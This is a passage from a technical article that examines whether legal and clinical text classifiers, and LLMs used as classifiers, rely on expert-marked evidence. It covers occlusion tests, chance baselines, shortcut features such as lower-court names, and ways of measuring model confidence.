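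Some of these gains in prediction are too small to mean much. Niklaus and colleagues trained the same two kinds of joint classifier three times each, from different random starting points. In German, macro-F1 averaged 68.9 without translations and 70.2 with them, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.5, so the German gain is probably real. In French, the averages were 71.1 and 71.5, and the standard deviation was as high as 1.1. In Italian, the averages were further apart, at 68.9 and 72.1, but the standard deviations were 1.2 to 1.4, so the gain of 0.56 that Santosh and colleagues found could easily be chance. It's unclear how much the evidence scores vary between training runs, because there are no such figures for them.

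### What guessing would score

F1 depends heavily on how common a label is, so an evidence score of 48.51 out of 100 is not necessarily better than one of 26.97. Each score needs to be compared with what guessing would achieve on the same texts.

Suppose the sign of the change were random, like a coin flip. Half of the supporting removals would then lower confidence, so recall would be 0.5. Precision would equal π, the share of all removals that the experts labeled as supporting. F1 combines the two:

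F1 = 2 × π × 0.5 / (π + 0.5) = π / (π + 0.5)

In German, π is 1,243 out of 12,568, or 0.099, which gives an F1 of 0.165, or 16.5 out of 100.

This assumes that the researchers pooled all the removals before calculating F1. They describe the scores in their table as covering "all instances from all four test sets", which suggests pooling, but they could have calculated F1 for each test set and averaged the four scores. The chance level would then be different, because supporting text is more common in some sets than in others. Another useful comparison is a rule that always answers "supports", which ignores the text but scores even higher than a coin flip because its recall is 1.

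| F1 for "supports" | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, pooled | 16.5 | 43.8 | 4.1 |
| Coin flip, four sets averaged | 21.6 | 40.5 | 11.2 |
| Always "supports", pooled | 18.0 | 56.0 | 4.2 |
| Always "supports", four sets averaged | 24.6 | 51.0 | 12.5 |
| The six classifiers | 15.1 to 27.0 | 40.2 to 48.5 | 11.2 to 19.7 |

Several results hold whichever way the researchers combined the sets. Both joint classifiers beat the coin flip in all three languages, although the one trained with translations does so by less than half a point in German if the scores are averages. The one-language classifiers don't beat it in German or French. In German, only the joint classifier without translations also beats the rule that always answers "supports" under both ways of combining the sets. In Italian, five of the six classifiers do.

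In French, none of them do. A coin weighted to land on "supports" 64% of the time would match the best French score of 48.51 if the removals were pooled. It's quite possible that confidence fell that often, because deleting almost any text can make a classifier less sure. The French scores therefore don't show whether the classifiers can tell supporting text from other text, since even a classifier that can may score below a rule that always gives the same answer.

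The raw scores can't be compared between languages, because a coin flip would score differently in each. Santosh and colleagues point out that "supports" scores highest in French, but a coin flip would also score highest there. The Italian scores are the lowest in the table but the furthest above a coin flip. The best Italian score is ahead by 15.6 points if pooled and 8.5 if averaged.

Comparing classifiers within a language is safer, because they were all tested on the same removals and so had the same chance level. The fall from 26.97 to 21.95 in German therefore can't be due to the mix of labels, though it could still be due to which 27 rulings were in the test.

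The low scores for opposing evidence make it much more likely that the researchers pooled the sets than that they averaged them. The scores range from 2.0 to 3.8 in German, from 1.4 to 2.0 in French and from 0.5 to 1.0 in Italian. A coin flip would score 3.1, 2.0 and 1.3 if the sets were pooled, but 8.5, 6.3 and 5.9 if they were averaged. Averaging would therefore mean that every classifier did far worse than chance. Either way, there's no sign that any classifier recognized opposing evidence in French or Italian, and at best a slight sign in German.

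### Single sentences in the thesis

Baumgartner's thesis allows a more direct check, for an earlier classifier of the separate one-language kind. It gives the percentage of removals that changed confidence in the right and in the wrong direction, leaving out those with no change at all. Together with the size of the test sets, the percentages imply these counts for single sentences:

| One sentence removed | German | French | Italian |
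|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting sentences whose removal lowered confidence | 35 of 87 | 26 of 84 | 20 of 47 |
| Opposing sentences whose removal raised confidence | 25 of 53 | 20 of 34 | 11 of 31 |

Across the three languages, the classifier reacted in the right direction to 37% of the supporting sentences and 47% of the opposing ones, both below the 50% expected by chance.

Wrong predictions partly explain this for the Italian classifier. It predicted approval in only 5 of the 23 complete rulings, although about half of the appeals had succeeded, so it must have been wrong about at least six or so. In those cases, a classifier that responded correctly to every piece of evidence would get every sign wrong, because each sign is defined relative to the classifier's own prediction. The French classifier was usually right, so its result of 26 out of 84 is harder to explain. The calculation may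 contain a mistake, because the thesis reverses the sign for predicted approvals, which is correct only if the recorded confidence is always the confidence in "approved".

One of Baumgartner's examples shows such errors. A court had convicted a woman of defamation after she failed to appear at her hearing. Years later, she asked for the case to be reopened, the cantonal court in Zurich refused, and the Federal Supreme Court approved her appeal. The experts marked her request to overturn the refusal as supporting this outcome, and the refusal as opposing it. But removing her request raised the classifier's score more than removing any other sentence, so the method identified it as the strongest opposing evidence. The sentences containing the request and the refusal both mention the Zurich court, its decision and a rejection. The sentence the method identified as the strongest support, which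 the experts considered neutral, says that the Zurich court declined to comment and the other parties didn't reply in time.

Baumgartner judges this example more favorably. The request scores 0.77 out of 1 on her measure of similarity in meaning to the true opposing sentence, and she suggests that the classifier picks out sentences with similar information. That may be so, but the two sentences support opposite outcomes, so a lawyer would not consider the classifier's choice nearly right.

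### Sentences that should not matter

Santosh and colleagues also report low scores for neutral text, from 11.9 to 19.1 in German and from 3.6 to 6.0 in French and Italian. Baumgartner had already concluded that her classifier was poor at distinguishing legally relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. The scores only weakly support her conclusion, because a sentence counts as neutral only if removing it leaves confidence *exactly* the same.

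In the thesis, removing a single neutral sentence left the classifier's confidence exactly unchanged in only 23 of 606 cases. In German, unchanged confidence was more common for supporting sentences (11 of 98) than for neutral ones (16 of 247), so it did not show that a sentence was irrelevant. The classifier may have been so sure of its prediction that rounding hid the difference.

Baumgartner noticed the problem and suggests a threshold, but warns that it might worsen the results for the other labels. Her scatter plots are better evidence than the scores. They show that removing some neutral sentences changed confidence a great deal, especially in French, and no reasonable threshold would count those as correct. She doesn't report how many such sentences there were, or whether removing them had more effect than removing supporting sentences of the same length.

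Removing the neutral sentences would have been a good control. Calculating the excess drop for each ruling would avoid the exact-zero rule and most of the problems with chance levels. Neither study reports it, though Santosh and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores the size of the changes and say a better measure is needed. The shortened texts are public, so anyone with the classifiers could still calculate it.

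### A few long rulings dominate

Pooling every combination gives more weight to rulings with many marked sentences, and the published totals show that the imbalance was large. For a ruling with *n* supporting sentences, the number of combinations of four divided by the number of combinations of three is (*n* − 3)/4. The French totals are 1,477 combinations of four and 659 of three, a ratio of 2.24. At least one French ruling must have a ratio that high, which requires 12 or more supporting sentences, although the French average is about 3.5. That ruling accounts for at least 793 of the 2,467 French removals of supporting text, or nearly a third. By the same reasoning, one German ruling must have at least 10 supporting sentences and account for at least 31% of the German removals.

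So the French score for "supports" depends largely on how a classifier handled one appeal. The German score could have fallen from 26.97 to 21.95 for a similar reason, if the translations changed the classifier's behavior on one or two long rulings. Resampling whole rulings would show how likely this is, though the confidence interval would probably be wide with 27 rulings of such unequal weight.

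The same problem makes it hard to interpret a striking trend in the thesis. As Baumgartner removed more text, the German classifier predicted "dismissed" more and more often:

| Sentences removed | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 50.0% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 61.9% | 48.0% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 71.0% | 48.3% | 74.4% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 45.6% | 65.4% |
| 4 | 86.9% | 41.1% | 57.1% |

The German classifier may predict "dismissed", the more common label, more often when it has less text. If so, many of its confidence drops for approved appeals would have come from the shorter text and not from the missing evidence. The percentage could also rise because the first row counts each ruling once, while the later rows count long rulings many times. A ruling with 15 neutral sentences appears 15 times in the second row for its neutral text alone, and 1,365 times in the last. If the classifier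 had predicted "dismissed" for the longest German rulings before any sentences were removed, the percentage would rise even if no prediction changed.

The French and Italian figures move in the opposite direction. This fits the second explanation slightly better, since those classifiers also learned from data with many more dismissals, but it isn't conclusive because each language had its own classifier. Settling the question would require following each ruling separately and counting how many of its shortened versions changed label.

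The trend also casts doubt on the thesis's apparent best result. When supporting sentences were removed from German rulings, the share of removals that changed confidence in the right direction rose from 40% for one sentence to 55%, 74% and 86% for two, three and four. Redundant evidence could explain the rise, since removing more of it leaves fewer substitutes, but so could a single long approved appeal on which the classifier became less confident whenever the text got shorter.

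### Easy cases, one training run and a misfitted temperature

The 74 rulings are easier to classify than most. Baumgartner favored short rulings and those that an earlier classifier had predicted correctly, with some exceptions in French and Italian. She also left out public law, where prediction is worst. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a joint classifier reached a macro-F1 of 57.4 in public law, compared with 81.4 in criminal law.

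This was reasonable because short texts take less time to mark and explanations of correct predictions are easier to interpret. But it affects the results considerably. Even with one sentence missing, Baumgartner's classifier had a macro-F1 of 86.0 in German and 88.9 in French on these rulings, while the same kind of classifier reached 68.5 and 70.2 on the complete test set. So when Santosh and colleagues compare prediction with the use of evidence, the prediction score comes from all the test rulings and the evidence score from a small, easier group. A classifier could improve on difficult rulings in ways that this group can't reveal.

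Baumgartner trained each classifier from a single random starting point, the one that had given the best results in earlier work. Another starting point might have produced different signs, particularly where the changes in confidence were tiny. Her Italian results also rest on an earlier set-up with a macro-F1 of 57.1 in Italian, which Niklaus and colleagues later raised to 68.2, apparently in large part by changing how the classifier fills unused blocks. The Italian figures in the thesis are therefore not a sound basis for judging the six newer classifiers.

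The thesis also fitted the temperature to the classifier's own predictions, which makes the sizes of the changes unreliable, including those in the scatter plots. This mistake could also explain some of the exact zeros, because it pushes confidences so close to 0 or 1 that the computer may round two different ones to the same number. Santosh and colleagues also used temperature scaling but don't describe how they fitted the temperature.

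None of these flaws suggests that the classifiers used evidence well. Santosh and colleagues conclude that current models "do not align well with the legal experts", and a later study by Namazov and colleagues had similar results. In the later study, a legal expert judged the passages that ISR and MaRC had extracted from ten human rights cases, without seeing the rest of the text. The passages neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to justify it in nine of the ten cases with ISR and seven of the ten with MaRC.

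That isn't conclusive either, because the extraction methods may have cut up facts that the classifier used in full. Many of the extracted passages were fragments such as "stated that, based", which no expert could accept as a reason. The Swiss test doesn't have this problem, because the experts chose the passages.

### Swapping the name of the lower court

The experts had also marked the name of the court whose decision was under appeal. Santosh and colleagues used these marks to test whether the name served as a shortcut. They replaced the name in each ruling with the names of the other lower courts found in rulings in the same language, which produced 1,054 altered texts that were otherwise unchanged. The thesis lists 13 courts in German, 16 in French and 9 in Italian (the later study mistakenly swaps the French and Italian counts).

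Changing the court's name doesn't affect the strength of an appeal, so an ideal classifier's output would stay the same. The average change in confidence was between about 1 and 6.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier, the language and the direction of the change. Some labels also flipped. The table gives flips from "approved" to "dismissed" first, then flips from "dismissed" to "approved".

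| Classifier | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one-language | 2.28% / 0.43% | 3.84% / 1.02% | 0.12% / 1.20% |
| The same, with translations | 2.56% / 0.22% | 1.24% / 0.82% | 0.32% / 2.19% |
| Separate, multilingual | 1.71% / 0.32% | 0.51% / 0.12% | 1.05% / 2.88% |
| The same, with translations | 4.56% / 2.56% | 1.53% / 3.07% | 2.56% / 3.85% |
| Joint | 3.13% / 1.99% | 0.51% / 2.56% | 4.92% / 4.24% |
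| Joint, with translations | 2.85% / 1.99% | 3.07% / 2.32% | 4.09% / 4.83% |

The highest rate is 4.92%, for the joint classifier in Italian. The smallest rates can't be simple shares of the texts, because 0.12% of 312 Italian texts is less than one text. They may be averages over courts or over training runs.

These rates show that the lower court's name can change a close prediction, but there's no baseline for judging how unusual that is. Replacing seven other words, such as a date or the name of a town, might change a few labels too. A lower court's name also often reveals the area of law, and the list includes both social insurance courts and criminal chambers. Some swaps therefore contradict the rest of the text, such as when a social insurance court appears in a criminal case, and the classifier may be reacting to the contradiction. A fairer test would only swap courts that hear the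 same kind of case.

The thesis's breakdown by court shows that such rates can come from very few rulings. In French, inserting the social insurance court of Vaud flipped 4 of 19 predictions (21%). In Italian, eight of the nine courts caused flips, all from "approved" to "dismissed", and most of these courts flipped exactly one text. A single borderline appeal that changed to "dismissed" under almost any inserted court name would produce this pattern. Baumgartner found no consistent bias for or against particular cantons or regions.

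In Italian, the joint classifier predicted better than the separate one-language classifier (70.62 against 67.82) and had a higher score for supporting evidence (18.82 against 11.24), yet it changed its label far more often when the court's name changed. Santosh and colleagues suspect that it had learned links between courts and outcomes. A classifier can learn to use more of the relevant facts and more of the shortcuts at the same time. A tester who had only removed the experts' evidence would have seen the improvement and missed the effect of the court names.

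## Whether more accurate classifiers rely more on expert evidence

In the Swiss study, adding translated rulings to the training data sometimes improved prediction but lowered the evidence scores. Findings for other kinds of text are just as mixed. A classifier can become more accurate by making better use of the evidence experts marked or by finding a shortcut, and its score on an ordinary accuracy test rises either way.

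### How a shortcut passes an accuracy test

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out labeled documents from the same source as the training documents. A shortcut that predicts the label in the training documents therefore works equally well on the test documents.

Suppose half of all benefit appeals are against the Northfield office, whose assessors are careless, and 85% of those appeals succeed, compared with 15% of appeals against other offices. One classifier uses the medical evidence and is right 80% of the time. Another uses only the name of the office and is right 85% of the time. Northfield then retrains its assessors, after which half of the appeals against each office succeed.

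| | Uses the medical evidence | Uses the office's name |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test appeals from the same years | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy after Northfield retrains its assessors | 80% | 50% |
| Average confidence drop without the marked evidence | 0.30 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the first row would choose the classifier that ignores the evidence.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, make the same argument about court rulings in general. They divide a case description into the facts that determine the judgment under the law and everything else, such as grammar and the writer's style. They list 25 patterns of association that a model might learn, and argue that 11 could fit the training data perfectly. Only one of the 11 corresponds to the law, and chance during training can decide which one the model learns. The argument is idealized, since real shortcuts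 rarely predict every label, but it explains why more training on similar data may not solve the problem.

A collection of cases from the European Court of Human Rights contains a real shortcut of this kind. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict whether the court had found any violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the court had rejected them on formal grounds, but the collection labeled them "no violation". The facts section has lower paragraph numbers in inadmissible cases because no separate section on procedure comes before it.

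A classifier trained on case text that included paragraph numbers had a macro-F1 of 81.23. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, its score fell to 51.16, little better than random guessing. A second classifier, trained without the numbers, scored 82.67. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate, but only the first depended on paragraph numbers. Deleting the numbers is an occlusion test of reliance on a shortcut rather than on expert evidence. Unfamiliar formatting may explain part of the fall, but a lawyer could have read the cases equally well without the numbers.

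Namazov and colleagues later checked the labels in the same collection and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled as non-violations were actual non-violations. A classifier may therefore score well on this collection largely by recognizing inadmissible cases.

Classifiers can also rely on shortcuts that resemble evidence. Chalkidis and colleagues found that their models tended to treat mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a claim of torture, even when nothing concrete in the case suggested torture.

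### Comparing simple classifiers with a neural network

The best evidence that accuracy and reliance go together comes from Carton and colleagues, who removed human rationales from the texts of six datasets. They compared logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, and its confidence fell by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, while that of the classic models fell far less. But the sufficiency results pointed the other way, with RoBERTa usually having lower raw scores than the simpler classifiers.

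Both results could arise because the simpler classifiers' confidence had less room to fall. That would make them seem not to rely on the evidence by the first measure, and to need nothing more than the evidence by the second. The raw scores are therefore poor evidence for or against a link between accuracy and reliance on expert evidence. Normalized scores are fairer, but even they could not establish a general rule, because the four types of classifier differ in much more than accuracy.

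Following a single classifier through training avoids this difficulty. RoBERTa's scores kept changing after its accuracy had settled, most visibly for sufficiency on FEVER. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness and accuracy peaked at different times. A developer who stops training once accuracy levels off may therefore get a classifier that relies on the evidence either more or less than it would after a little more training.

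Comparing a classifier's right and wrong predictions can also mislead, because the measure of reliance can itself depend on whether the prediction was right. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured how much the probability of the correct label fell when only the rationale was left. In one task, a BERT model was right 62 percentage points more often on the tenth of texts with the largest falls than on the tenth with the smallest. They take this as a sign that the unmarked text mattered for the correct predictions. But some of the difference comes from how they defined the score, since the probability of the correct label can fall a long way only if it was high to begin with, and in that case the prediction was probably right.

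### Three studies of human rights cases

Three studies examined whether classifiers of human rights cases use what lawyers consider relevant. None removed expert-marked passages and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence, so their evidence is indirect.

After dealing with the paragraph numbers, Santosh and colleagues looked for other shortcuts, which they call distractors. They trained small decision trees to predict outcomes from words and short phrases, deleted the words the trees had used, and repeated the process. A legal expert sorted the deleted words into distractors and words with legal meaning. The researchers also treated the accused country and the length of the text as distractors.

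To stop the classifier from using the distractors, they trained it together with extra components for detecting the distractors in its internal representation of the text. The training rewarded the classifier for predicting the outcome and penalized it whenever these components detected them.

The study measured agreement with experts using integrated gradients, which scores each word by how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a blank text to the real one. If the expert had marked eight paragraphs, for example, agreement was the share of the eight highest-scoring paragraphs that the expert had marked. This is not an occlusion test, because it removes no evidence from the text.

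| Task | Agreement, random paragraphs | Agreement, ordinary classifier | Agreement, distractors suppressed | Macro-F1, ordinary | Macro-F1, distractors suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there any violation? | 28.22 | 29.73 | 34.48 | 81.23 | 81.53 |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 36.65 | 39.07 | 44.84 | 68.42 | 66.75 |
| Which articles did the state violate? | 36.65 | 40.10 | 45.95 | 58.80 | 58.06 |
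| The same, with the invoked articles given | 36.65 | 41.36 | 44.91 | 68.23 | 69.26 |

Agreement rose by roughly 4 to 6 points, while macro-F1 changed by less than 2 in either direction. Classifiers can therefore differ in how well they match an expert without differing much in accuracy. The ordinary classifier had its highest macro-F1 on the first task, but there it matched the expert only 1.5 points better than a random choice of paragraphs. The improvements in agreement are modest, given that each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Even the best classifier mostly selected paragraphs that the expert had not marked.

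Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, compared a classifier's most influential paragraphs with those the court cited in its reasoning. For each article of the human rights convention, the classifier predicted whether the applicant had invoked it successfully, invoked it unsuccessfully or not invoked it. Its F1 scores for these labels were 78, 17 and 96. The researchers ranked the paragraphs by integrated gradients and by a form of occlusion, which masks one paragraph at a time and measures how the network's internal representation shifts between two labels. But they compared the occlusion ranking with human choices only at the end, as in the test on Indian court cases.

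Across the three labels, the rank correlations with the court's citations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, while random rankings reached 0.045. These correlations are very weak, since a perfect ranking would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 if the court cited 30% of the paragraphs. It could not score 1 because the court either cites a paragraph or doesn't. The result also depends on the ranking method. For violated articles, masking gave a statistically significant correlation of 0.088, and integrated gradients gave −0.003. The court's citations are an incomplete record of the evidence, which would weaken any correlation.

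In another experiment, they altered the network's internal representation so that a simple classifier could no longer detect a particular legal concept. Erasing a concept did not change how well the network predicted outcomes by a statistically significant amount. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, for many concepts, the simple classifier had been no more accurate than a rule that always gave the more common answer, so there may have been little to erase. The largest drop in F1 was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a serious loss if a larger sample confirmed it.

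The study by Namazov and colleagues comes closest to an occlusion test with expert evidence. They removed passages and measured the change in confidence, but the passages were selected with the extraction methods MaRC and ISR rather than by experts. The table adds the sufficiency scores to the results already described.

| Passages chosen by | Normalized comprehensiveness | Normalized sufficiency | Cases in which the expert found them neither supportive nor sufficient |
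|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.78 | 0.61 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.62 | 0.28 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice | 0.45 | 0.25 | Not judged |

MaRC did well on both measures, while ISR's sufficiency was close to chance. A fairly accurate classifier, with an F1 score of 0.77, therefore depended heavily on text that usually made little sense to a lawyer as a reason for the outcome. Many of the passages were fragments, which may partly explain why they made little sense to the lawyer.

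A second expert had marked 91 passages in the same ten cases. They contained less text in total than MaRC's passages (3,959 tokens against 5,183), and the first expert judged them far more sufficient. Rerunning the classifier without them would have directly tested its reliance on expert evidence, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

### Training on expert evidence

If relying on expert evidence made classifiers more accurate, teaching them to do so should improve their predictions. The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues did raise accuracy, but their classifier was a much simpler one. The usual method for neural networks adds a penalty during training:

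total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is high when the words ranked as important by an attribution method differ from the words people marked. The weight of this penalty is λ. Ross and colleagues used an early version in 2017 that based importance scores on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, examined whether such training helps on shifted data, meaning data that differs from the training data. They used three kinds of test:

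- **Unseen datasets** contain texts from other sources for the same task.
- **Contrast sets** contain small edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "big dog" with "small dog". A model passes only if it gets the original and every edited version right.
- **Functional tests** contain artificial sentences that each check one ability, such as handling negation.

Across two tasks and six datasets, training on rationales had little effect on results for familiar data but could greatly improve results on shifted data. It helped even when only some training texts had rationales marked, or when the marks came from a general list of important words.

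In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found little support for the idea that these models did better because they relied more on the marked words. They trained a classifier on short excerpts from film reviews (SST) and tested it on SST and four collections of longer reviews, averaging results over 15 training runs. They also used ALTI, an attribution method not used in training, to measure how well the words important to the classifier matched those marked by humans. A score of 50 on this measure is chance level.

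| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon | Match with the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 | 59.0 |
| Penalty based on the top layer's attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 | 64.5 |
| Strict limit based on attention in all layers | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 | 87.9 |

The first five columns of figures are macro-F1 scores. The ordinary penalty slightly raised the average on all four shifted collections, partly because fewer training runs went badly. Attention in the top layer matched the marks much better (78.6, up from 35.6), but the match improved only a little when measured by ALTI and not at all by a third method. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network had changed the one layer that the penalty measured and still used other words in the layers below. The strict limit made the network rely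 more on the marked words, but macro-F1 fell on every collection, by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

This is good evidence against the idea that more reliance always means better predictions. It doesn't show that expert evidence is a poor guide, because the SST marks came from a simple rule applied to people's ratings of individual phrases. The meaning of a review also depends on the words that connect and qualify those phrases, and a network may make too little use of them if it has to focus on the marked text. Ferreira and colleagues used attribution methods throughout, so an occlusion test on the same three classifiers would be a useful check.

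Later results vary with the model. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on 14 versions of six tasks. Adding the penalty raised each model's average F1 score on only six to eight of the 14 versions. The clearest benefit was for BERT in recognizing arguments, where its score rose by 14% on topics absent from the training data and 1% on familiar topics. The other three models gained little or nothing on this task.

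Poor annotations of the evidence may explain some of the failures. Chalkidis and colleagues trained a model to select the paragraphs the human rights court had cited. Its F1 score was 73.1, compared with 73.7 for a model that used every paragraph. Its selections matched the expert's annotations no better than a similar model's did when trained without the citations (51.4 against 51.9 out of 100), perhaps because the citations leave out some of the evidence.

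But even a very large set of passages marked by specialists brought little improvement in Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* The task was to identify from a pathology report which of 69 possible sites a cancer had started in. The researchers used the marked passages as extra, very short training texts instead of adding a penalty.

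| Training texts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| The same reports and 96,679 marked passages | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| The same reports and 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

A second type of network gave the same order, although the gaps in accuracy were smaller. Metzner and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants the highest accuracy should pay specialists to label more reports rather than mark evidence. Joshi and colleagues conclude that marking evidence is a better use of annotators' time, but they tested on data that differed from the training data. Metzner and colleagues tested on reports from the same cancer registries as the training reports, where a shortcut learned in training would still work.

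### When the classifier knows something the expert missed

The expert's marks have been the standard so far, but a classifier learns from thousands of documents and may find valid evidence that no expert thought to mark. If so, a small drop in confidence when the marked sentences are removed may be due to a gap in the expert's knowledge rather than a fault in the classifier.

Unmarked text often contains useful information. Like Zaidan and colleagues, Metzner and colleagues found that classifiers trained on texts without the marked passages did better than those trained on the marked passages alone. In a hate speech task, Kamp and colleagues mostly got better results by training on words marked by any annotator than by training only on words marked by all of them. A single careful expert might therefore leave out words that help. However, these results don't show that the extra information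 is valid, because a shortcut would also improve accuracy on similar texts.

Deciding between the two explanations requires a separate test on data where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. Suppose a benefit classifier relies on sentence 5, which says the claimant has worked for the same employer for nineteen years. Long service could be valid evidence if people with steady jobs seldom stop working without a serious medical reason. It could also be a shortcut if Northfield is a town of old factories where many people stay in one job and most appeals succeed because assessors are careless.

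The tester can collect appeals that date from after Northfield retrained its assessors and run the classifier on them with and without the sentence about length of service. If removing the sentence lowers accuracy, it carries information that doesn't depend on the careless assessors. If accuracy stays the same or rises, the classifier had probably learned a shortcut. This comparison also needs a control removal.

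A feature that still predicts outcomes in new data may be unacceptable as a reason for a decision. An unexpected sign that predicts a disease in every hospital is worth investigating, but in law some stable predictors, such as the judge's identity, are never a valid ground for a decision. A lawyer has to decide whether a tribunal may take a stable predictor into account.

Santosh and colleagues had an expert judge only words that had already proved predictive, and the expert could accept some as legally relevant and reject others. A tester could likewise ask an expert whether unmarked sentences that strongly affect a classifier are evidence, which would take little of the expert's time. The tester would mix in sentences that have no effect so that the expert doesn't know which ones the classifier used. If the expert had marked sentences 3 and 7 and now accepts sentence 5, the tester should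 add it to the rationale and repeat the occlusion test with all three removed.

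## Testing large language models used as classifiers

Most of the classifiers described so far learned their task from thousands of labeled documents, but a large language model can classify documents without that training. The tester pastes the benefit appeal into a prompt and asks the model whether the tribunal will approve or dismiss it.

The tester can still remove sentences 3 and 7 and compare the answers, but the comparison is harder to interpret. The model answers in words, so the tester needs a way to measure its confidence. The prompt is part of the classifier, so mentioning there that text is missing can change the answer. The model's training data may have included the real ruling. The model's explanation may also cite a sentence that didn't affect its answer.

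### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a one-word answer, the tester can read the probabilities of "approved" and "dismissed". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, did this with Chinese criminal cases, subtracting the model's raw score for "charge not established" from its score for "charge established". With two possible answers, this difference is the log-odds.

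Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, compared diagnoses by the probabilities a model assigned to their option letters. They warn that these scores are not calibrated and that a model may favor certain letters or positions, which the tester can check by reordering the options. The scores also show effects that don't appear in the answers. Removing a family history of myasthenia gravis lowered one model's margin for that diagnosis by 9.50 on the log scale without changing its answer. In another model, a smaller drop of 6.13 changed the answer.

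Token probabilities are not always available for closed models. They are also of little use if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the last token then mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached.

Asking for a percentage works with any model, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that stated confidence is not a reliable signal. It can also be too coarse to show the control drop of 0.03, for example when a model only states multiples of 10.

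The third way is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The counts reflect variation in the reasoning as well as in the final word, but they depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, a model that answers in one word, with underlying confidences in "approved" of 0.90 for one text and 0.60 for another, would give that answer about 96% and 64% of the time. At a temperature of 0, the answers should all be the same, but small differences remain. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) ran a model twice on 1,000 clinical notes at temperature 0, and the model answered 700 of them the first time and 694 the second.

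| Source of the confidence | Runs per text | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1, or a few with reordered options | Preference for a letter or position, uninformative after written reasoning |
| Stated percentage | 1 | Unreliable and often coarse |
| Share of repeated answers | Dozens | Sampling noise, dependence on temperature |

### How many repeats a test needs

Suppose the true shares of "approved" are *p*₁ for one version of the appeal and *p*₂ for another, with an average of *p̄*. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, the tester needs roughly this many repeats of each version:

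*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Comparison | Shares of "approved" | Repeats of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Full appeal and appeal without the marked sentences | 0.90 and 0.60 | 32 |
| Control removal and marked removal | 0.87 and 0.60 | 41 |
| Full appeal and control removal | 0.90 and 0.87 | About 1,770 |

Five repeats are far too few for a single document, because they would show no drop about 21% of the time even if the true probability fell from 0.90 to 0.60. Five repeats of each version would be enough over 100 similar appeals, however, because sampling noise would give the average drop a standard error of about 0.03. Differences between the appeals would add to that error.

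Label flips are even noisier. If the tester runs each version of the benefit appeal once, there is a 36% chance (0.90 × 0.40) that the label changes from "approved" to "dismissed", even though "approved" is the more probable answer for both versions. Taking the majority of five answers only reduces the chance that the shortened appeal is labelled "dismissed" from 40% to 32%.

### Telling the model that text may be missing

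The tester can add a third answer, "not enough information", as in fact-checking, and state in the prompt that parts of the document may be missing. A change to that answer suggests that the model detected the missing text, whereas a change to "dismissed" means that it used the remaining text as grounds for dismissal.

Allowing "not enough information" as a third answer also changes the size of the drop in confidence. Suppose confidence in "approved" falls from 0.90 to 0.45, "not enough information" rises from 0.04 to 0.49, and "dismissed" stays at 0.06. The whole drop of 0.45 has moved to "not enough information", so it isn't comparable with the drop of 0.30 measured with two labels.

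Models don't always decline to answer when they should. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classified models' responses to questions as correct, wrong or abstaining. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary, large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the text was inadequate, while small models abstained or made mistakes even when it was adequate. Models were also often right without adequate text because they had memorized the answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from medical exam questions. Five leading models still chose an option in 55% to 81% of 500 questions from one exam collection and 53% to 82% of 490 from another. Prompts that emphasized safety reduced these rates but did not solve the problem.

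A notice that text is missing can by itself make a model abstain. In Andrew's experiment, Mistral Small was asked whether a diagnosis came before a treatment in synthetic clinical notes. It gave an answer for 58.9% of 579 intact notes. When Andrew added a sentence saying that the time information was missing, without removing anything, it gave no answer for any of them.

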